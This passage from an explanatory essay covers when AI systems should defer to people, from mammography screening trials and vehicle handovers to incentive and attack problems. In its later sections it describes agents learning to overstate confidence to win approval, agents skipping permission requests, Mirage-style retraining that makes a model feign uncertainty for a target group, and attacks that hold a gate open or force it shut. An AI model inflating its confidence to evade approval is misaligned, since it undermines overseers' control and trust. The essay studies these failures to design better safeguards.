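| | Cancers found | Healthy women correctly cleared |
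|---|---|---|
| Average radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Software alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Software for confident cases, radiologist for the rest | 89.8% | 94.4% |

The software decided 63% of the cases. It was worse than the radiologists overall, but the combination was better than either, because the software was most accurate where it was most confident.

CoDoC, which Dvijotham and colleagues described in 2023, learns when diagnostic software should defer to a doctor. It needs past cases that include the software's score, the doctor's opinion and the true diagnosis. It uses them to find the scores at which the doctor is more likely to be right than the software, and defers at those scores. It therefore accounts for how good the fallback is, which an ordinary confidence threshold ignores. On British mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual double reading without missing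 more cancers, and reduced the doctors' workload by 66%.

Both studies replayed old decisions. The radiologists had originally read every case, most of them easy, but under the new arrangement they would see only the hard ones. Suppose a radiologist correctly reads 99% of the easy 63% of cases and 90% of the remaining 37%. Overall accuracy is almost 96%, but using that figure for the deferred cases would predict less than half of the errors that would actually occur. Leibig's simulation avoids this mistake because it uses the radiologists' decisions on the same hard cases, but it cannot show how tired or cautious they would become if every case were hard.

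Two large prospective studies have since tested AI in working screening programmes. MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, assigned about 106,000 women either to ordinary double reading or to a process in which software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that the new process found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for double reading, and needed 44% fewer readings.

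Detecting more cancers helps only if some of them would have caused harm. Gommers and colleagues (2026) therefore counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the results showed that the new process was not appreciably worse.

MASAI allocated cases using a score that estimates how likely cancer is, not how likely the software is to be right. The software could therefore give a low risk score to an unusual image that it had no good basis for judging, such as one of a badly positioned breast, and that image would get less human attention. A radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial did not test what happens when software decides alone.

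PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women, came closer. Its software, a product of the company where Leibig worked, labelled mammograms as normal when its confidence was high and left uncertain ones unlabelled. If a radiologist cleared an image that the software had rated highly suspicious, a warning prompted the radiologist to look again. Eisemann and colleagues (2025) reported 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and the warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

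PRAIM used something like confidence to sort cases, but only to advise the radiologists, who still read them all. The radiologists also chose when to use the software. The analysis adjusted for the differences this might cause, but it cannot rule them out as a randomised trial could. There is now strong evidence that AI can help in screening, but the evidence for letting it decide the cases it is confident about without a human reader is weaker, because in these studies it comes mainly from simulations.

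The expert's judgement may not be independent of the machine's. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced were correct 20% of the time when the suggestion was wrong. A doctor who sees the software's opinion first is therefore a poor safeguard against its mistakes. When the software defers a case, hospitals could hide its opinion until the doctor has recorded a verdict.

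### What a fallback needs

The premise that the fallback is safer than carrying on can be put as an inequality. Let q be the probability that the takeover succeeds. Withdrawing authority is safer only if

q × (risk after a successful takeover) + (1 − q) × (risk after a failed one) < risk of carrying on.

Suppose a car in fog has a 2% chance of crashing if it carries on, a 0.1% chance if an alert driver takes over, and a 10% chance if the handover fails. Handing over is then safer only if it succeeds at least 81% of the time. If the car slows down first, and this cuts the chance of a crash after a failed handover to 4%, a success rate of 52% is enough. Slowing down makes safety less dependent on the driver, which is a strong reason to do it before anything else.

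How often a handover to the driver succeeds depends first on how much time the driver has. Designers should compare that time with how long slow drivers need to take over and steady the car, and test this with people who were doing something else before the handover. If the slowest drivers cannot take over in time, as when they are asleep, the car needs a fallback that works without them.

An operator needs enough staff to handle the worst event that could make many cars need help at once, such as a power cut or a flood. It can rehearse such an event by simulating requests for help from a large part of the fleet. If the staff cannot keep up, the operator can run fewer cars in a storm or let the cars handle the easier cases without help.

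Independence is harder to test because shared causes are easy to overlook. It helps to list what else would be disabled by each fault that causes the system to lose authority. Blocked pitot probes removed the A330's stall protection along with its autopilot, and a power cut can disable both the traffic lights a car relies on and its phone network. The list should include people, since glare can also blind the driver and a wrong suggestion can also mislead the doctor.

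A vehicle also needs somewhere safe to stop, and the distance to the next safe place limits how far its perception may decline before it must act. On a motorway with a continuous hard shoulder, a car can continue until its sensors are noticeably worse. It must stop before entering a five-kilometre tunnel without a shoulder unless it can reliably reach the other end.

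## Incentives and attacks that distort the confidence signal

Stopping, deferring and asking for help all have drawbacks, so somebody usually gains when an AI system is allowed to keep acting. A software agent may earn more reward if it reports high confidence, and the company that runs it may save money by lowering the confidence required to act. Others gain when the system is kept from acting, such as a lender who wants to turn certain people away without openly refusing them.

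### A reward for approval

Suppose a software agent (a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks) edits a company's code. Before each change it reports a probability r that the change will work, and a higher r makes approval more likely. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* describes the agent's payoff as

V(r) = w_C × S(r, p) + w_A × q(r) × R.

Here p is the true chance of success, S scores the accuracy of the report, q(r) is the chance of approval, and R is the reward for doing the task. The weights w_C and w_A set how much accuracy and approval count.

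A common choice for S is the *Brier score*, which is minus the squared difference between the report and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Its average is

−p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r² = −(r − p)² − p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on r, so without a reward for approval the best report is the truth, r = p. With the reward, the best report is where the slope of V is zero:

−2w_C(r − p) + w_A × R × q′(r) = 0, which gives r = p + w_A × R × q′(r) / (2w_C).

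If reporting more confidence makes approval more likely, the slope of the approval rule, q′(r), is positive, and the system does best by reporting more confidence than it has. The penalty for exaggerating is the square of the exaggeration, so overstating confidence by one percentage point adds only 0.0001, while the chance of approval rises in proportion to the exaggeration.

For example, let the chance of approval be q(r) = r², with w_C = 1, w_A × R = 0.2 and p = 0.6. Then q′(r) = 2r, and the best report solves r = 0.6 + 0.2r, which gives r = 0.75.

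| Report | Accuracy penalty | Chance of approval | Reward from approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (the truth) | 0 | 36% | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| 0.75 | 0.0225 | 56% | 0.1125 | 0.090 |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 81% | 0.162 | 0.072 |

A sharp threshold can produce larger exaggerations. If the operator approves every report of at least 0.9 and nothing below it, the agent gains by reporting 0.9 whenever w_A × R > w_C × (0.9 − p)², where p is the true chance of success. With the same weights, this holds for every task with p above 45%.

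An operator who knows the weights can compensate by raising the threshold to p_min + √(w_A × R / w_C), so that only tasks with a true chance of at least p_min are approved. This works if all tasks carry the same reward and the raised threshold is no higher than 1. The correction therefore fails first for the actions that need the most certainty. The reward for approval can be up to 25% of the accuracy weight when p_min is 0.5, but only 1% when p_min is 0.9.

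If training rewards the total payoff, it favours whichever reports earn the most, so the agent can learn to exaggerate its confidence without planning any deception. Exaggeration is slow to detect, especially when it is small. By a standard bound used in the paper, about 270 outcomes at a similar level of confidence are enough to detect an exaggeration of 15 percentage points with a 5% risk of error either way, but detecting one of 5 points takes about 2,400.

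### Three aims that conflict

In the paper's main theorem, an agent is *helpful* if it always picks the most valuable action, *calibrated* if it always reports the true chance of success, and *autonomous* if the operator approves everything it does. The theorem is that an agent cannot be all three if the most valuable action sometimes has a chance of success below the operator's threshold for approval, because the operator will not approve that action if the agent reports its chance honestly.

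With a sharp threshold, the agent can still achieve any two of three goals: picking the best action, reporting its confidence honestly, and acting without permission. It can pick the best action and report honestly, but then it has to wait for permission. It can pick the best action and act alone if it exaggerates its confidence. Or it can report honestly and act alone if a safe enough action exists, though that action will be less useful, such as patching one file instead of redesigning the module.

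The theorem assumes that the agent knows its true chance of success, that the operator does not, and that honest reports earn the best accuracy score. Language models hardly know their chances that well. The impossibility result also comes close to restating the purpose of a gate, since a gate that never refused an honest agent would be pointless. The payoff calculation is more useful because it shows that reports can become dishonest without anyone deciding that they should.

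"Calibrated" has an unusually strict meaning here. An agent can pass an ordinary calibration test by reporting its average success rate for every task, and if that average is above the threshold, the agent can also be helpful and autonomous. But its reports give no information about the task at hand, like those of a car that reports 95% confidence in all weather.

### What the 540 configurations show

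The paper tests the theory on Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open language model, with 100 tasks in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming. The model wrote up to 32 answers to each task, and software picked the one with the highest payoff. The payoff combined the Brier score for the actual outcome with a bonus if the confidence reached a threshold. The 540 configurations combined six answer counts, six bonus sizes, three thresholds and five random seeds. Confidence came from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, because in an earlier run its stated confidence was 100% for 93% of the selected answers.

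With 32 answers to choose from, the largest bonus raised the average squared error of the confidence by 41% compared with no bonus. Without a bonus, choosing among 32 answers halved the error, so selection alone did not cause the increase. On tasks that the model got right less than 70% of the time, 66% of the selected answers had a confidence just above a threshold of 0.7, compared with 19% when there was only one answer. All five of the paper's predictions held, both for this model and for two other small models, Gemma 2 9B and Yi 9B.

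The paper reports standardised effect sizes from 1.10 to 5.35, where anything above 0.8 usually counts as large. According to the paper, the top of this range is inflated because the calculation treats each answer, rather than each task, as a separate observation. The paper also reports that two of the five tests differ from the versions fixed in advance.

A more basic limit is that no model learned to exaggerate. The selection formula included a bonus for clearing the threshold, so the software was likely to favour answers that cleared it. The experiment confirms that the arithmetic works on real model outputs, but it is still unknown whether training an agent with such a reward has the same effect.

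### Commitment, separation and monitors with nothing to gain

One remedy is *commitment*. The operator fixes in advance which tasks the agent may do alone and requires it to decline any task whose chance of success, honestly estimated, is below the threshold. Those tasks still get done if a competent person or system takes them over. But the agent would still gain by exaggerating its chance of success, so something has to enforce the rule, and small exaggerations take thousands of outcomes to detect.

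The operator can instead have a second model, the *critic*, report the confidence in place of the actor. Training rewards the critic only for accuracy, which removes the incentive to exaggerate. The critic needs as much information about the task as the actor has. In the paper's version, nobody does the tasks that the critic blocks, so an operator would probably want to add a fallback.

A critic's calibration score can also make the gate look safer than it is. If the critic's typical error falls by a factor of 10, its calibration loss falls by a factor of about 100, but the number of tasks it wrongly lets through falls only by a factor of about 10.

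The theorem doesn't apply to a monitor that gains nothing from approval. A program that counts saturated pixels earns no reward when the car speeds up, and the check that compares the Boeing 737 MAX's two vanes earns no reward either. The theorem also doesn't explain overconfidence in models whose training never scored their calibration. That overconfidence can arise because people prefer answers that sound confident, and better training might fix it.

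The people who build the monitor can reintroduce the incentive. If engineers try 32 versions and keep the one that interrupts customers least, they apply much the same pressure as the software that picked among 32 answers, even though no version gains anything from being chosen.

### Software agents that should ask first

Many coding agents are supposed to ask for approval when they are unsure. Their stated confidence is a poor guide to when they should ask, even when they have no incentive to misstate it. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 programming tasks. Another copy of a model then reviewed each finished change and estimated the chance that it was correct.

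| Model | Actual success | Average estimate | Chance that a success got a higher estimate than a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 55% |

Recalibration could correct the averages, but it wouldn't improve the ranking in the last column, which is close to the 50% expected by chance. A gate that accepted every change with an estimate of at least 70% would have let through 72% of the failed changes. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewer to look for bugs, that share fell to 45%, at a little over twice the cost. The reviewing copy gained nothing from approval, so separating the reporter from the actor removes a motive to exaggerate but doesn't prevent ordinary misjudgement.

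Overconfidence also leads to bad decisions. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine programming contracts, chosen so that a model could complete about half. Each contract paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but every model's estimates were too high. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and came to accept only about half of the contracts. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and made almost no profit.

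Barkan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked through a long task, while Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 nearly always fell. The difference may arise because Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, whereas Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate copy that was watching. The falling estimates did little to distinguish successes from failures, since they fell about as much for both.

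An agent also has to notice that something is missing before it can ask about it. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks, and let agents ask a simulated person for them. Four leading models solved 75% to 89% of the tasks when they had all the information, but only 4% to 24% when they had to decide what to ask. The benchmark is deliberately severe because an agent must find every gap to pass, whereas in ordinary work a guess is sometimes right.

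Agents may also ask less often in practice than tests suggest. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models scenarios such as clearing out a downloads folder, where moving a file to the trash is reversible and deleting it permanently is not. The models often chose to ask the user first when judging a proposed action, but all ten asked less often when they had to do the same tasks with tools. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of cases in the first test and 4.2% in the second. The cause is unclear, since the second test also hid the proposed action and never mentioned permission.

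Written rules worked much better. When Pochampally gave three of the models explicit policies about when to ask, the models applied them with at least 97% accuracy. An operator should therefore list the actions that always need approval, such as permanent deletion, and have separate software block them until a person agrees. The operator can then use the agent's confidence to add requests for approval, but not to remove any.

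Training can improve the confidence signal. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small agent on simulated household tasks and scored the confidence it reported at each step against the final outcome. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it completed as many tasks as before. It mostly learned to recognise which tasks it would fail, and was less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Trinh and colleagues trained a larger model with a reward for relevant questions, and it then asked better questions and solved more tasks.

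Neither reward included a term for getting past a gate. An operator who also rewards the agent for finishing without interruptions gives it an incentive to exaggerate its confidence, and Hathidara's results do not show whether the improvement would hold under that incentive.

### Pressure to loosen the threshold

People who run a gate face a similar temptation, because they pay for every deferral but seldom see an error. Suppose a delivery company's robots defer 500 cases a month to staff, at $4 each. A manager lowers the threshold so that the robots handle 400 of those cases alone, saving $19,200 a year. If each of these cases has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 million accident, the expected loss is $480,000 a year. But the company has a 62% chance of getting through the first year without such an accident, in which case the manager's decision will look like a success.

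British police lowered the confidence threshold of a facial recognition system after forces complained, although the system searches a database and does not act by itself. In September 2024, police chiefs learned from a government-commissioned review that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold to a level that significantly reduced the bias. It reversed the decision a month later because forces had complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads".

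The higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56% to 14%, according to DESIblitz, which cites the Guardian. Those figures include both right and wrong matches, so they don't show how many useful leads the police lost. The forces could count the missing matches within weeks, but people would never know that the higher threshold had spared them from a wrong match.

One case does not show how common such pressure is, and the evidence for it in vehicles and robots is thin. Tesla made its degradation alert quieter, but its reasons are not public. Loosening a gate is sometimes the right choice, as it probably was for the insulin pumps that used to leave automatic mode too often.

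Some police forces restrict such changes. South Wales Police uses a match threshold of 0.64 and can lower it only "with a full rationale", according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. The force does not need a court's approval to lower it.

A company can get evidence sooner by recording how often its staff overrule the robots on deferred cases. If staff correct 20 of the 400 cases each month, the manager can see what the robots would have got wrong without waiting for an accident. Someone who does not pay for the deferrals should then approve the new threshold, for the same reason that a critic should not share the actor's reward.

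### Refusing people under cover of uncertainty

An operator can also gain by making a gate close. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants. Because regulators might notice if it refused them openly, the lender has its model label them "uncertain" and sends them into a slow review with extra demands, until many give up.

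They show that such a model is easy to build. Their method, *Mirage*, retrains a model so that its probabilities for a chosen group are almost evenly spread, with a slight tilt towards the right answer. With C possible answers and a tilt of ε, the right answer gets a probability of

ε + (1 − ε) / C.

In a test on loan data, the model predicted whether a borrower would repay. The target group was people under 35 with low credit scores who wanted a home improvement loan. With two possible answers and a tilt of 0.2, the target confidence for this group is only 60%, so a gate set at 70% would defer most of them. Yet 94% of the model's predictions for the group were still correct, the same as before, and its overall accuracy did not change either, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would find nothing wrong.

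The manipulation shows up in the model's calibration, because the model is right far more often than its confidence implies. The average calibration error rose only from 0.9% to 2.9%, since the group made up about 2% of the data, but the error was 11% in the confidence band where the retraining had put the group. Rabanser and colleagues therefore propose that an auditor check each band separately, using cases the auditor supplies.

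Companies may not want to show an auditor their models, so the proposed check uses a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets a company prove cryptographically that its model passes the test without revealing anything else about it. The proof takes about 0.4 seconds per case for the loan model but an estimated 333 seconds for a model that reads faces. At those rates, 1,000 loan cases would take about seven minutes and 1,000 faces almost four days.

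The audit works only if the auditor's cases include enough people from the affected group, and the auditor may not know which group that is. A lender can also choose a larger tilt, which is harder to detect but separates the group less clearly from other applicants. Poor calibration can also be accidental, so a failed audit is a reason to investigate, not proof of discrimination. The audit also would not catch a lender whose model reports accurate confidence but whose staff review some people's applications more slowly.

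The same audit could expose an agent that exaggerates. If the agent reports a 90% chance of success for every task whose true chance is between 45% and 90%, its success rate on those tasks will be well below 90%. The operator has to find out how the approved tasks turned out, which is easier for a code change that passes or fails a test than for a medical decision.

### Attacks from outside

An outsider can attack a gate by hiding degradation, so that the system keeps its full authority while its perception is wrong, or by provoking a needless fallback. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) similarly distinguishes between manipulating uncertainty to hide errors and manipulating it to deny service. Rabanser and colleagues also cite work showing that tampered training data can make a model abstain on many inputs, which blocks the service or sends large numbers of cases to people.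 In a robotaxi fleet, that could overload the remote staff, much as a power cut did in San Francisco.

Tests against natural faults give no assurance against either kind of attack, because they measure how often the gate fails on average over the conditions that nature produces. If m(x) is the chance that the gate fails in situation x,

risk from natural faults = average of m(x) over the situations that occur,

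risk from an attacker = highest m(x) among the situations the attacker can create.

Suppose a monitor misses one in 1,000 naturally degraded images. An attacker who finds a kind of image that it always misses can raise the miss rate to 100% by using only that kind. The statistical guarantees of selective prediction also fail under such an attack, because they depend on future cases coming from the same source as the calibration cases.

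Redundant sensors provide less protection against an attacker than against random faults. Two independent sensors rarely fail in the same hour by chance, but an attacker who can disturb both can do so at the same time. An occasional false alarm may also be tolerable when it comes at random, but an attacker could trigger one whenever the car is in the fast lane.

Raising the confidence threshold makes it harder for an attacker to keep the gate open but easier to close it, and lowering it does the opposite, so changing the threshold can't solve both problems. A designer can reduce both risks by adding a signal that the attacker would have to manipulate separately, such as radar alongside a camera. Skilled testers should also try both to keep the gate open when it should close and to close it when it should stay open. Any success reveals a weakness, but a better attacker might still succeed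 where the testers fail.

Some protections work even if the attack goes undetected. A limit on speed or force caps the damage when an attacker keeps the confidence signal falsely high. When an attacker forces the signal low, the damage depends on the fallback, so a car that can slow down and continue to a lay-by is a less attractive target than one that stops where it is.
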